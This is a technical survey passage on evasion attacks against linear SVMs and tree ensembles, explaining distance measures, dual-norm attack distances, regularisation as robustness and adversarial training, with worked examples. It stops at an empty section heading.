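# Defences against adversarial examples for linear SVMs and tree ensembles

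## Linear SVMs, tree ensembles and attacks at test time

A linear support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that gives each feature of an input a weight, adds up the weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. A tree ensemble is a classifier that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, each of which sorts an input by a short series of yes-or-no tests. Like neural networks, both can misclassify an input when someone makes a small, well-chosen change to it. Making such a change at test time, after training is over, is called an evasion attack, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. Examples of evasion attacks include a spammer misspelling "cheap" as "che4p" to get past a filter and a malware author padding a program with code that never runs.

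Linear SVMs and tree ensembles are still common where the input is a list of features rather than images or text, and much of that use is in security. In *Benchmarking Android Malware Detection*, Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2025) trained several older models on about 159,000 Android apps. A linear SVM reached an accuracy of 0.96, a random forest 0.97 and CatBoost, a boosted-tree package, 0.98, compared with 0.97 for a detector built on a BERT-style language model. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) released boosted trees as the reference detectors for a collection of 3.2 million files, covering Windows and several other file types. Their main detector detected 94.5% of the malware in the test set at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In finance, where card fraud alone cost 33.41 billion dollars in 2024, *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes boosted trees as a common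 production choice for fraud detection.

Pretrained neural networks for tabular data now lead the TabArena leaderboard reproduced in *TabAbax* (2026), so accuracy is no longer the main argument for trees, but speed still matters a lot. *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (2026) proposes boosted trees as a screen for hostile interactions with language-model agents, partly because they run fast. In all these applications an attacker benefits when the classifier is wrong, so its owner needs to know more than its accuracy on unaltered data.

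### The evasion problem

Take a classifier $c$, an input $x$ and some distance $d$ between inputs. The attacker wants the nearest input that gets a different label:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x') \neq c(x).$$

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) uses this form. The minimum is the smallest attack distance of $x$. Each input has one such value, and a larger value is better for the defender.

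A second version of the problem sets an attack budget, the largest change the attacker may make, and looks for the change within that budget that pushes the classifier furthest towards the wrong answer. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, prefer this version for judging security, arguing that a real attacker has no reason to stop just across the boundary. The two versions are linked, since a correctly classified input stays correctly classified under every attack within the budget exactly when its smallest attack distance is larger than the budget. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which this holds.

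Research on evasion predates the work on neural networks. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces early instances to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and then to spam filters in 2004. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, posed almost the same problem for a naive Bayes spam filter, which adds up one term per feature much as a linear SVM does. Their attacker looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth. Dalvi and colleagues solved this as an integer linear program, an optimisation over whole-number variables, and Kantchelian and colleagues later used a closely related method on trees.

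Gradient-based attacks came in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to evade SVMs and small neural networks in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, while Szegedy and colleagues independently found that tiny changes to images fooled deep networks, and coined the term "adversarial examples". Biggio and Roli complain, with some justification, that many later papers treat the deep-network result as the start of the whole field.

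### Four ways to measure a change

Apart from the classifier, the only choice in the evasion problem is the distance $d$. Most of the literature uses one of four distances. The table gives their definitions and their values for two changes to a 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image with brightness from 0 to 1.

| Distance | What it measures | One pixel changed from 0 to 1 | All 784 pixels changed by 0.05 |
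|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features changed | 1 | 784 |
| L1 | sum of the sizes of the changes | 1 | 39.2 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 1 | 1.4 |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 1 | 0.05 |

A spammer who wants the message to stay readable needs to change few words, so the natural measure is L0, or L1 if the features are word counts. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek) uses a weighted L1 distance, since some words matter more to the spammer than others. Someone altering an image so that a viewer notices nothing can change every pixel, provided no pixel changes much, so L-infinity or L2 is the natural measure. When features are either present or absent, as in many malware detectors, L1 equals L0, and L-infinity is useless because every change has size 1, however many features it alters.

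Distance only roughly measures what an attacker can do. Zeng and colleagues point out that a fraudster may control the details of a transaction or a self-reported field but not a credit-bureau record, and that some altered records are impossible, such as those with a negative amount. When they attacked a neural network on loan data, they averaged 3.7 successful attacks if they discarded the impossible records afterwards, and 2,832.3 if they built the constraints into the attack with the same budget.

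### The linear classifier and the SVM

A linear classifier computes a score

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b,$$

where $w$ holds one weight per feature and $b$ is a constant, and it assigns the label +1 or −1 according to the sign. The points where the score is zero form a flat surface, the decision boundary. Many such surfaces may separate the training data. The SVM picks the one that leaves the widest gap, or margin, between itself and the nearest training points.

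Real data rarely separate cleanly, so the SVM has to allow some violations and charge for them. The charge is the hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - y f(x))$, where $y$ is the true label. For a point with $y = +1$, a score of 2 costs nothing, a score of 0.4 costs 0.6 even though the label is right, and a score of −1 costs 2. The standard training problem, which Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, give in an equivalent form, is

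$$\min_{w,\,b} \;\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert_2^2 \; + \; C \sum_i \max\bigl(0,\, 1 - y_i f(x_i)\bigr).$$

The first term is a regularisation penalty on the weights, and keeping it small makes the margin wide. The constant $C$ sets how much the training errors count relative to this penalty.

An attacker who knows the weights also knows how much each change to the input moves the score. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, by Lowd and Meek, shows this on a naive Bayes filter and a logistic regression filter, both trained on half a million Hotmail messages. Neither is an SVM, but both reduce to weights and a threshold. Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold, which means that adding any set of words with weights summing to −1 gets half of the blocked spam through. Logistic regression was the better filter by the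 usual standard, missing 31% fewer spam messages at the same false-alarm rate. Yet its most negative weight was −0.63, so a single added feature could move a typical blocked spam message almost two-thirds of the way to the threshold. For naive Bayes the most negative weight was −0.13. How far a change of a given size can move the score depends on how the weights are spread, and the dual norm of $w$ measures this for each distance measure.

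### Trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree has no weights of this kind. Each internal node tests one feature against a threshold, the input follows the branch that matches, and the leaf where it ends up holds the output. Kantchelian and colleagues illustrate their attack with a tree that is small enough to trace by hand, with two features, $x_0$ and $x_1$:

```
x0 < 2 ?
  yes:  x0 < 1 ?
          yes:  -2
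          no:   +1
  no:   x1 < 1 ?
          yes:  -1
          no:   +2
```

The input (0, 3) passes both tests on $x_0$ and reaches the leaf with value −2, so its label is negative. The smallest change that flips the label is to raise $x_0$ from 0 to 1, which sends the input to the leaf with value +1. Raising $x_0$ only to 0.99 does not change the label.

With one tree, an attacker can check every leaf. Suppose we add a second tree that outputs +1 if $x_1 < 2.5$ and −1.5 otherwise. The input now scores −2 − 1.5 = −3.5, and the old attack yields 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is still negative. Two other attacks work. Raising $x_0$ to 2 gives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, with one feature changed by 2. Raising $x_0$ to 1 and lowering $x_1$ to just under 2.5 gives 1 + 1 = 2, with two features changed by 1 and about 0.5. The first attack is smaller under L0, and the second is smaller under the other three distances.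 With hundreds of trees that share features, the number of combinations grows, and finding the smallest successful change becomes a hard search problem.

Practitioners build these ensembles in two main ways. A random forest trains its trees separately, each on a random resample of the data and with a random choice of features available at each split, and averages their outputs. Boosting trains them in sequence, so that each new tree corrects the errors of the sum so far. XGBoost, a widely used boosting package, adds at round $t$ the tree $f_t$ that minimises, in the notation of *SHIELD-IDS* (2026),

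$$\sum_i l\bigl(y_i,\; \hat{y}_i^{(t-1)} + f_t(x_i)\bigr) + \gamma T + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

Here $l$ is a loss, $\hat{y}_i^{(t-1)}$ is the score from the trees already built, $T$ is the number of leaves in the new tree and $w$ is the vector of values at those leaves. As in the SVM, the objective includes a squared penalty, but it applies to the leaf values and not to the thresholds that an attacker has to cross.

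The score of a tree ensemble is flat between thresholds and jumps at them, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives an attack no direction to follow. The failure of a gradient attack therefore does not show that the ensemble is robust. *SHIELD-IDS* adds boosted trees to an intrusion detector partly as protection against gradient attacks. Zeng and colleagues ran a gradient attack on XGBoost but did not count the results as evidence of robustness.

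### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the full model, including its weights or thresholds. NIST makes this strong assumption to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker can at most query the model and see its outputs. Gray-box settings fall between these two. In the one that matters most for SVMs and trees, the attacker knows which features the model uses and can collect similar data, but has never seen the model. In a transfer attack, this attacker trains a substitute model, creates adversarial examples against it, and hopes they also work on the target. Biggio and Roli note that using a smooth model as the substitute also makes it possible to attack trees with gradients.

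In Lowd and Meek's spam experiments, attackers with no access to the filter could still get spam past it, but they had to add more words than attackers who could probe it with test messages. Those without access picked words that were frequent in ordinary English and rare in public collections of spam. With the best choice of English text, adding 112 words got half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes, and adding 149 did the same for logistic regression. Attackers who could send test messages needed about 30 words for either filter.

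### Exact and best-effort attacks

An exact attack provably finds the smallest attack distance, which takes little more than arithmetic for a linear classifier but requires a solver for a tree ensemble. A best-effort attack reports the smallest successful change it finds, which is only an upper bound on the true minimum. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) stresses that a security guarantee needs a lower bound. Verification provides one by proving that no change within a budget alters the decision.

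The gap between the two can be large. Šrndić and Laskov reported in 2013 that their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of malicious PDF files against an SVM with a nonlinear kernel, and they attributed this to the kernel. In retrospect, Biggio and Roli attribute it to the attack, which suited linear classifiers, and a gradient attack later defeated the same kind of detector. For neural networks, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, found that a stronger search sometimes brought robust accuracy well below what the established attacks had indicated. For trees, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports an XGBoost model that seemed nearly unaffected by an attack that estimates gradients from queries, but failed badly against a random search.

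This makes it risky to compare numbers across model types, and the best-known comparison has this problem. Kantchelian and colleagues measured attack distances for seven models on 100 images of handwritten digits and plotted all the results in one figure. They used exact attacks on the linear models, the tree ensembles and a piecewise-linear classifier, but only best-effort attacks on the neural network and on an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. The trees were the easiest to evade under every distance, and the RBF SVM was "apparently" the hardest. The evidence that trees are more fragile than linear models on this task is solid, because the attacks on both were exact. The RBF SVM's first place is much less certain, as is the neural network's lead over the trees, because a better attack could only reduce the distances measured for those two models.

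## What regularisation does for a linear SVM under attack

An attacker who adds a change $\delta$ to an input $x$ moves a linear classifier's score from $w \cdot x + b$ to $w \cdot x + b + w \cdot \delta$. The shift does not depend on $x$, so finding the smallest attack comes down to how large $w \cdot \delta$ can be for a change of a given size. For a change of size 1, the answer is the dual norm of $w$, which Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, define as

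$$\lVert w \rVert_* = \sup\{\, w \cdot \delta \;:\; \lVert \delta \rVert \le 1 \,\}.$$

Here $\lVert \delta \rVert$ is whichever norm measures the attacker's change. The dual norm of $w$ is the L2 norm for L2 changes, the L-infinity norm (the largest absolute weight) for L1 changes, and the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute weights) for L-infinity changes.

A change of size $\varepsilon$ can therefore shift the score by at most $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_*$. This is Hölder's inequality, and as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a change in the right direction reaches the bound exactly. To bring the score to zero, the attacker needs $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_* = |w \cdot x + b|$, so the smallest attack distance is

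$$d(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert_*}.$$

(Strictly, a change of this size only reaches the boundary, and the attacker has to go very slightly further.)

The best attack depends on the norm. Under L1, the attacker puts the whole change on the feature with the largest absolute weight. Under L2, the attacker moves straight along $w$. Under L-infinity, the attacker changes every feature with a nonzero weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named the L-infinity attack the fast gradient sign method. It is exact on a linear model but only an approximation on a neural network. L0 is not a norm and has no dual. If features can take any value, changing one feature is always enough. If they have limits, the attacker starts with the features that can push the score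 furthest.

### Two classifiers with the same score

This example uses the input $x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ with $b = 0$ to compare a classifier that relies on one feature with one that spreads its weight evenly.

| Weights | Score | L1 distance | L2 distance | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 2/1 = 2 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 |

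Both classifiers give the input a score of 2. Against the first, the attacker only has to lower one feature from 0.5 to 0, whatever the norm. Against the second, the attacker has to lower all four features by 0.5 or make some other change that adds up to 2. Spreading the weight makes the L1 distance to the decision boundary four times as large and the L2 distance twice as large, but leaves the L-infinity distance unchanged. The score alone is therefore a poor measure of robustness, and spreading the weights more evenly helps only against some attackers.

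The example also bears on a disagreement about why linear models have adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attribute them to high dimension. With $n$ features and an average absolute weight of $m$, an L-infinity change of size $\varepsilon$ can shift the score by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ although no single feature moves by more than $\varepsilon$. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, reject this and say that adversarial examples exist when the boundary lies close to the data, whatever the dimension. If we extend the even classifier from 4 features to $n$, the score becomes $n/2$ and the L1 norm of the weights becomes $n$, so the L-infinity distance stays at 0.5. Tanay and Griffin are right in this case, because the score grows in proportion to the shift an attacker can cause. The growth that Goodfellow and colleagues describe becomes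 a problem when many features have weight but carry little signal.

### Small weights are not the point

Regularisation can make a linear SVM harder to attack only by changing the direction of $w$ relative to the data, along with the offset $b$. It is often explained as a preference for small weights, but shrinking the weights is not enough. Dividing $w$ and $b$ by 1,000 after training also divides the score and the dual norm by 1,000, so the distance to the boundary stays the same. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) also point out in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* that every positive multiple of $w$ defines the same boundary.

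It changes the direction because the hinge loss, unlike the boundary, does depend on scale. Write $D$ for the signed distance of a training point from the boundary, positive on the correct side and negative on the wrong one. Then $y f(x) = \lVert w \rVert_* D$, and the hinge loss is

$$\max(0,\; 1 - \lVert w \rVert_* D).$$

Tanay and Griffin study L2 regularisation at the two extremes of the weight norm. When the norm is large, only misclassified points have a significant loss, so training mostly reduces how far points fall on the wrong side of the boundary. When the norm is small, every point has a positive loss that falls steadily with $D$, so training maximises the average distance of the data from the boundary. The penalty determines where the classifier falls between these extremes.

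The effect appears in a small data set with ten positive training points at (1, 0), ten negative ones at (−1, 0) and one stray positive point at (−0.5, 0.1). With $b$ fixed at 0, the standard SVM's solution is $w = (1, C/10)$ for any $C$ between about 0.05 and 150. A larger $C$ means weaker regularisation.

| C | Weights | Score of the 20 clean points | Their L2 attack distance | Stray point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
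| 1 | (1, 0.1) | ±1 | 0.995 | wrong |
| 10 | (1, 1) | ±1 | 0.71 | wrong |
| 100 | (1, 10) | ±1 | 0.10 | right |

Each clean point has the same score in every row. To classify the stray point correctly, the SVM has to put a large weight on the second feature, along which the clean points do not vary, and an attacker can then perturb that feature to attack any of them. The table also shows why a small norm often goes with robustness in practice. The hinge loss keeps these points' scores at ±1, so their distance from the boundary is one divided by the norm.

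For two classes of equal size, Tanay and Griffin derive the average signed distance exactly. If $i$ and $j$ are the mean points of the two classes and $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and the line joining them, then

$$d_{\text{adv}} = \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert j - i \rVert_2 \cos\theta.$$

The two had introduced this view of the problem in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). The average distance is largest when $\theta = 0$, the direction used by the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each input to the class with the closer mean. They then trained SVMs on every pair of handwritten digits, with 3,000 images per class and 81 penalty strengths. Weak penalties gave the lowest training error, strong ones the greatest average distance, and intermediate ones the lowest test error. However, the average distance does not depend on $b$, so a large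 value does not guarantee high robust accuracy. At very high penalties, some of their SVMs had a near-ideal direction but a badly placed boundary and a very high error rate.

An experiment on telling 3s from 7s shows most clearly how much a better weight direction helps. It used logistic regression, a close relative of the SVM with a smoother loss. Goodfellow and colleagues' model had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% when the attacker could change every pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Galloway and colleagues set the weights to the average 3 minus the average 7, the nearest-centroid direction, and this alone cut the error under attack by 39 percentage points. Further training with an L2 penalty gave an error of 59% under attack and 4% on clean images. When they trained from scratch with much stronger penalties, the clean error stayed at about 4%, and the error under attack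 was 64% with an L2 penalty and 43% with an L1 penalty.

These are real gains for a small loss of accuracy, but an error rate of 59% on a two-class problem is still worse than random guessing. Galloway and colleagues also warn against trusting any single figure. An L1 penalty about ten times stronger reduced the error under this attack to 25%, but they doubted that the resulting model was robust in general.

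### Regularisation as protection against moved training points

Xu and colleagues proved that a weight penalty is equivalent to protection against a particular adversary. This adversary may move the $m$ training points by $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_m$, subject to a total budget $c$ that all the points share. Their Theorem 3, in the special case that matters most here, is as follows. If no linear boundary separates the two classes in the training data, then for every $w$ and $b$

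$$\max_{\sum_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert \le c} \; \sum_{i=1}^m \max\bigl(0,\, 1 - y_i f(x_i + \delta_i)\bigr) \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^m \max\bigl(0,\, 1 - y_i f(x_i)\bigr) + c \lVert w \rVert_*.$$

For every classifier, the worst hinge loss the adversary can cause equals the ordinary hinge loss plus a norm penalty. Minimising the worst-case loss is therefore the same as minimising the penalised loss.

The proof shows first that the left side cannot exceed the right, and then that the adversary can reach it.

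1. Moving $x_i$ by $\delta_i$ lowers $y_i f(x_i)$ by at most $\lVert w \rVert_* \lVert \delta_i \rVert$, from the definition of the dual norm. The hinge loss never has a slope steeper than 1, so the loss on that point rises by at most the same amount.
2. Adding this up over all the points, the total loss rises by at most $\lVert w \rVert_* \sum_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert$, which is at most $c \lVert w \rVert_*$. So the left side is no larger than the right.
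3. Because the data are not separable, at least one training point $x_t$ lies on the wrong side of the boundary, whichever $w$ and $b$ we picked. The adversary spends the whole budget on this point and moves it in the worst direction. Its hinge loss was already positive, so every further drop in $y_t f(x_t)$ adds to the loss in full, and the total rises by exactly $c \lVert w \rVert_*$. So the left side is no smaller than the right.

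Steps 1 and 2 hold for any data, and only step 3 requires the data to be non-separable. Step 3 fails, for example, when the weights are (1, 1, 1, 1), with an L2 norm of 2, and every training point has $y f(x) \ge 2$. With an L2 budget of $c = 0.25$, the adversary can lower one score by at most 0.5, which leaves it at 1.5 or more, so the hinge loss is still zero. The penalty, however, is $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$. On separable data, the penalty is therefore only an upper bound on the loss the adversary can add.

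The proof also shows that the worst adversary needs to move only one point. The full theorem therefore covers a family of adversaries, including one who may move only a single point by up to $c$, and they all lead to the same penalty. The theorem also allows any additional penalty on $w$ and $b$, which appears unchanged on both sides.

The standard SVM penalises $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert_2^2$ rather than $c \lVert w \rVert_2$. The two forms produce the same set of classifiers as their constants vary, and comparing their slopes at the solution gives the conversion $c = \lVert w \rVert_2 / C$. The budget implied by a given $C$ therefore depends on the trained weights and can't be known before training. *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026) reports an experiment in which an SVM was trained without the penalty, with the training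 data assumed uncertain instead. Raising the uncertainty changed the test accuracy much as lowering $C$ does.

Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, brought the theorem into the study of evasion, arguing that an evasion attack is essentially a kind of noise added to the input. They describe its conditions, including non-separability, as mild and easy to verify in practice. This seems fair for noisy data with few features, but it is much less clear when features outnumber training points, since $m$ points in general position in $d$ dimensions are always separable if $m \le d + 1$. Their digit experiment had 500 training images with 784 pixels each, so the non-separability condition may well have failed there.

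### Why a shared budget does not protect each input

A bigger difficulty in applying the theorem to evasion is that its adversary must split a total budget $c$ across all the training points, while spammers have no shared budget. With 1,000 training points and $c = 1$, the adversary can move one point by 1, or all of them by 0.001. A spammer who alters 1,000 messages by 1 each makes a total change of 1,000.

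Covering an attacker who can move every point by $\varepsilon$ requires a shared budget of $c = m\varepsilon$, so the penalty grows in proportion to the size of the training set. Xu and colleagues consider this overly conservative, and they are right for noise, which is what they had in mind. Noise rarely pushes every point in its worst direction at the same time, but evasion attackers do.

Even with a budget this large, the theorem controls a sum of losses. A low sum can limit how many points the adversary pushes across the boundary, but it doesn't guarantee any particular point a minimum distance from the boundary. The theorem is also about training points. Xu and colleagues use it to prove a result about new data by treating the test set as a perturbed copy of the training set and pairing up nearby points. But those test points are unaltered random draws, so the allowance for perturbation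 covers natural variation rather than an attack.

A regularised SVM may still be robust. The distance formula gives a linear classifier's robust accuracy directly, as the share of test inputs with $y f(x) > \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_*$, so there is no need to infer robustness from a theorem about training.

### When the attacker can change every input

If each point may move by up to $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, the worst-case hinge loss on a point is

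$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} \max\bigl(0,\, 1 - y f(x + \delta)\bigr) = \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y f(x) + \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_*\bigr).$$

The attacker wants to make $y f(x + \delta)$ as low as possible and can lower it by at most $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_*$. The hinge loss never falls as $y f$ drops, so the change that lowers $y f$ most also gives the highest loss. Nguyen, Tran and Nguyen (2026), in *Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines*, prove this for L2 changes with a separate budget for each point, and *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) gives the formula for any norm. Nguyen and colleagues credit the model to Xu and colleagues, which is a little misleading because Xu and colleagues state the per-point problem but attribute it to earlier work and present their shared budget as an alternative.

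The formula looks almost like the penalised SVM, except that the norm is now inside the hinge. Take the weights (1, 1, 1, 1) again, with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 per point. The L1 norm of the weights is 4, so the attacker can lower any score by 0.4. For three points with label +1, the losses are:

| Score | Hinge loss | With 0.4 added outside the hinge | With 0.4 added inside the hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
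| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| −1 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The norm term disappears for any point far enough on the correct side of the boundary that $y f(x)$ exceeds $1 + \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_*$. The attacker cannot cause any loss on such a point, and it no longer influences the weights. For every other point, the norm term counts in full. In effect, training on this loss penalises the norm with a coefficient of $\varepsilon$ times the number of points on which the attacker can still cause loss, and this number changes during training. An ordinary penalty with $c = m\varepsilon$ counts all $m$ points, including those that are already safe.

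Goodfellow and colleagues found the same difference in logistic regression, where L-infinity attacks put the L1 norm of the weights inside the loss. They describe L1 weight decay as "more 'worst case'" than adversarial training (training on worst-case inputs), because the weight decay penalty remains even when the margin is large. They also noted that adversarial training makes the fit worse if the model already fits the data poorly, because few points then have a large enough margin to switch off the norm term.

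In terms of the signed distance $D$, the per-point loss is $\max(0,\, 1 - \lVert w \rVert_* (D - \varepsilon))$. This formula subtracts the attack budget $\varepsilon$ from the distance and multiplies the result by the norm $\lVert w \rVert_*$. Galloway and colleagues similarly describe adversarial training as translating the data relative to the loss, and weight decay as rescaling the loss.

A training point with zero per-point loss has $D \ge \varepsilon + 1/\lVert w \rVert_*$, so no attack within the budget can change its predicted label. This guarantee holds for each such point individually, unlike that of the shared-budget theorem. It applies only to training points, and a new input may still lie close to the boundary.

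Training still needs a separate penalty if every training point can be more than $\varepsilon$ from the boundary. Many directions of $w$ can then bring the loss to zero if the weights are scaled up enough, so the loss alone doesn't determine which to use. Nguyen and colleagues keep the usual $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert_2^2$, which makes the problem strongly convex, so it has a single best solution. Their analysis shows that $w$ in the per-point version is a weighted sum of training points, similar to that in the standard SVM, but the budget shrinks it towards zero. If the budget is too large for the data, the best $w$ is exactly zero and the classifier is useless.

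Their work mainly aims for speed, and the irrelevance of distant points helps. Their method identifies training points whose entire region of possible positions lies on one side of the margin, and uses this to reduce the problem before training finishes, without changing the final classifier.

### The Wasserstein version

The theorem of Xu and colleagues needs non-separable data, and a later result removes this condition by giving the adversary more freedom. In *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017), Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani treat the $N$ training points as a probability distribution, with a weight of $1/N$ on each point. The adversary may replace it with any distribution within Wasserstein distance $\rho$. This distance is the lowest cost of turning one distribution into the other, where moving a small amount of probability costs that amount times how far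 it travels. If the adversary cannot change labels and the features can take any value, the worst-case average hinge loss is exactly

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^N \max\bigl(0,\, 1 - y_i f(x_i)\bigr) + \rho \lVert w \rVert_*.$$

The penalty is the same as before, and its strength is now the radius $\rho$. The equality holds for separable data too, because the adversary no longer has to move whole points. Take a training point with $y f(x) > 1$, and so no hinge loss. The adversary splits off a small share $\eta$ of its probability and moves it a distance of $\rho N / \eta$ in the worst direction. The cost is $(\eta / N) \times (\rho N / \eta) = \rho$, which is the whole budget, and the average loss rises by

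$$\frac{\eta}{N} \left( \frac{\rho N}{\eta} \lVert w \rVert_* - \bigl(y f(x) - 1\bigr) \right) = \rho \lVert w \rVert_* - \frac{\eta}{N} \bigl(y f(x) - 1\bigr).$$

The last term accounts for crossing the flat part of the hinge loss, where moving the point does not increase the loss. As $\eta$ shrinks, this term vanishes and the increase approaches $\rho \lVert w \rVert_*$.

So the equality depends on an adversary who can move a tiny fraction of the data an enormous distance. This is impossible with pixels between 0 and 1, or with features that record whether a word is present. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues also cover bounded features, but the resulting problem is a larger convex program rather than a plain norm penalty. They also show that the adversary in the earlier result, who moves whole points by an average of at most $\rho$, can never do more damage than the Wasserstein adversary.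 For the hinge loss, the two do equal damage when the data are not separable. For logistic regression, equality is not guaranteed even then, because the slope of the logistic loss approaches its maximum but never reaches it.

They regard the assumption that labels never change as untenable in most applications. If changing a label has a finite cost, the adversary can also mislabel points, and the problem no longer reduces to a simple penalty. For evasion, fixed labels are reasonable, since a disguised spam message is still spam. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) uses the same fixed-label reduction for the SVM, in a setting where part of the training data may also be corrupted.

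The Wasserstein version comes closer to a guarantee at test time. If the true distribution lies within $\rho_1$ of the training data, and an attacker then moves each new input by up to $\varepsilon$, the attacked distribution lies within $\rho_1 + \varepsilon$ by the triangle inequality. A penalty of that strength therefore gives an upper bound on the error rate under attack. The bound applies to the overall error rate, not to individual inputs, and is informative only if it is below 1, which is hard to achieve with many features. In general, with $N$ training examples and $n$ features, the required $\rho_1$ shrinks only at the rate $N^{-1/(n+1)}$, so even with ten features, halving it takes about 2,000 times as much data. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues obtain a much better rate for ordinary test loss by restricting the weights.

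### Recent results on adversarial training

Adversarial training of a linear classifier needs no search for attacks, because the formula for the worst case is known. What recent work has examined is which classifier the training ends up with. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, studied logistic regression under L-infinity attacks with budget $\varepsilon$, where the loss on each point is

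$$\ln\bigl(1 + e^{-y\, w \cdot x + \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1}\bigr).$$

The attacker can move each training point anywhere within a box around it. If some linear boundary through the origin separates the boxes of one class from those of the other, gradient descent with any constant step size provably converges to the direction that separates them with the widest L2 margin. Earlier work had proved this only for step sizes that shrink exponentially with the square root of the dimension, which nobody uses in practice.

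One of their examples is small enough to check by hand. It has two positive points, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), and an attack budget of 0.25. Standard training tends towards the direction (2, 1), and adversarial training towards (1, 0). The robust classifier ignores the second feature because the attacker can reduce it to zero for the first point. This makes the first point, which is the more exposed of the two, harder to attack under L-infinity but easier to attack under L2. Its L-infinity attack distance rises from $1.25/3 \approx 0.42$ to 0.5, and its L2 distance falls from 0.56 to 0.5.

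Convergence is very slow. The error in the direction after $t$ steps shrinks like $\ln \ln t / \ln t$, and no faster on this example. That expression is still about 0.19 after a million steps, so a model trained this way for a realistic time may be some way from its limit. Feng and Paudice also proved that for any budget and any number of steps, there is a data set on which the training loss is still well above its minimum after that many steps. The loss eventually approaches its minimum on any fixed data set, but no single rate holds for all data sets. For a linear SVM, it is probably better to use a convex solver, which solves the per-point problem directly.

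Adversarial training also does not determine which penalty to add. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) split a linear classifier's robust error into the ordinary error and the boundary error, which is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly but that an attacker can make it misclassify. They calculated both exactly for Gaussian data, in the limit where the numbers of features and training points grow together.

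Against L-infinity attacks, an L1 penalty (the dual norm) beat an L2 penalty when training data were scarce and the attack budget was large. The advantage came from the boundary error, which vanished under the L1 penalty, but not under the others tested, as the amount of data per feature went to zero. With no attacker, L2 was expected to be the better choice on such data. At intermediate attack strengths, the best penalty was neither L1 nor L2. When the penalty was the sum of $|w_j|^r$, the best exponent $r$ moved smoothly from 2 towards 1 as the attack grew stronger. Real spam and malware features are nothing like the independent Gaussians behind these results, so one penalty will overtake another at a different attack strength.

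## Matching the SVM's penalty to the attacker's costs

Researchers proposed protecting linear classifiers by spreading the weight over many features before anyone had analysed which attackers this stops. In *Nightmare at Test Time* (2006), Globerson and Roweis warned against putting too much weight on any single feature, especially where sensors can fail or the feature distribution changes over time. They knew that regularisation can spread the weight, but considered it too generic because it does not adapt to the task.

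Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, applied the idea to deliberate evasion. A spammer can guess fairly well which words a filter relies on most, and a linear filter gives those words the largest weights. With more even weights, the spammer has to change more words. One of their methods, averaging, trains several linear classifiers, each on a random subset of the features, and averages their weights. Some subsets leave out the strongest features, so the classifiers trained on them give more weight to the weaker ones. The average is itself a linear classifier, so it runs as fast as a single one.

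Averaging does not determine how even the weights should be. It also relies on the assumption that even weights are good in general, but they do not help against an attacker who can change every feature by the same small amount, as the earlier comparison of two classifiers with the same score showed.

### The dual-norm rule

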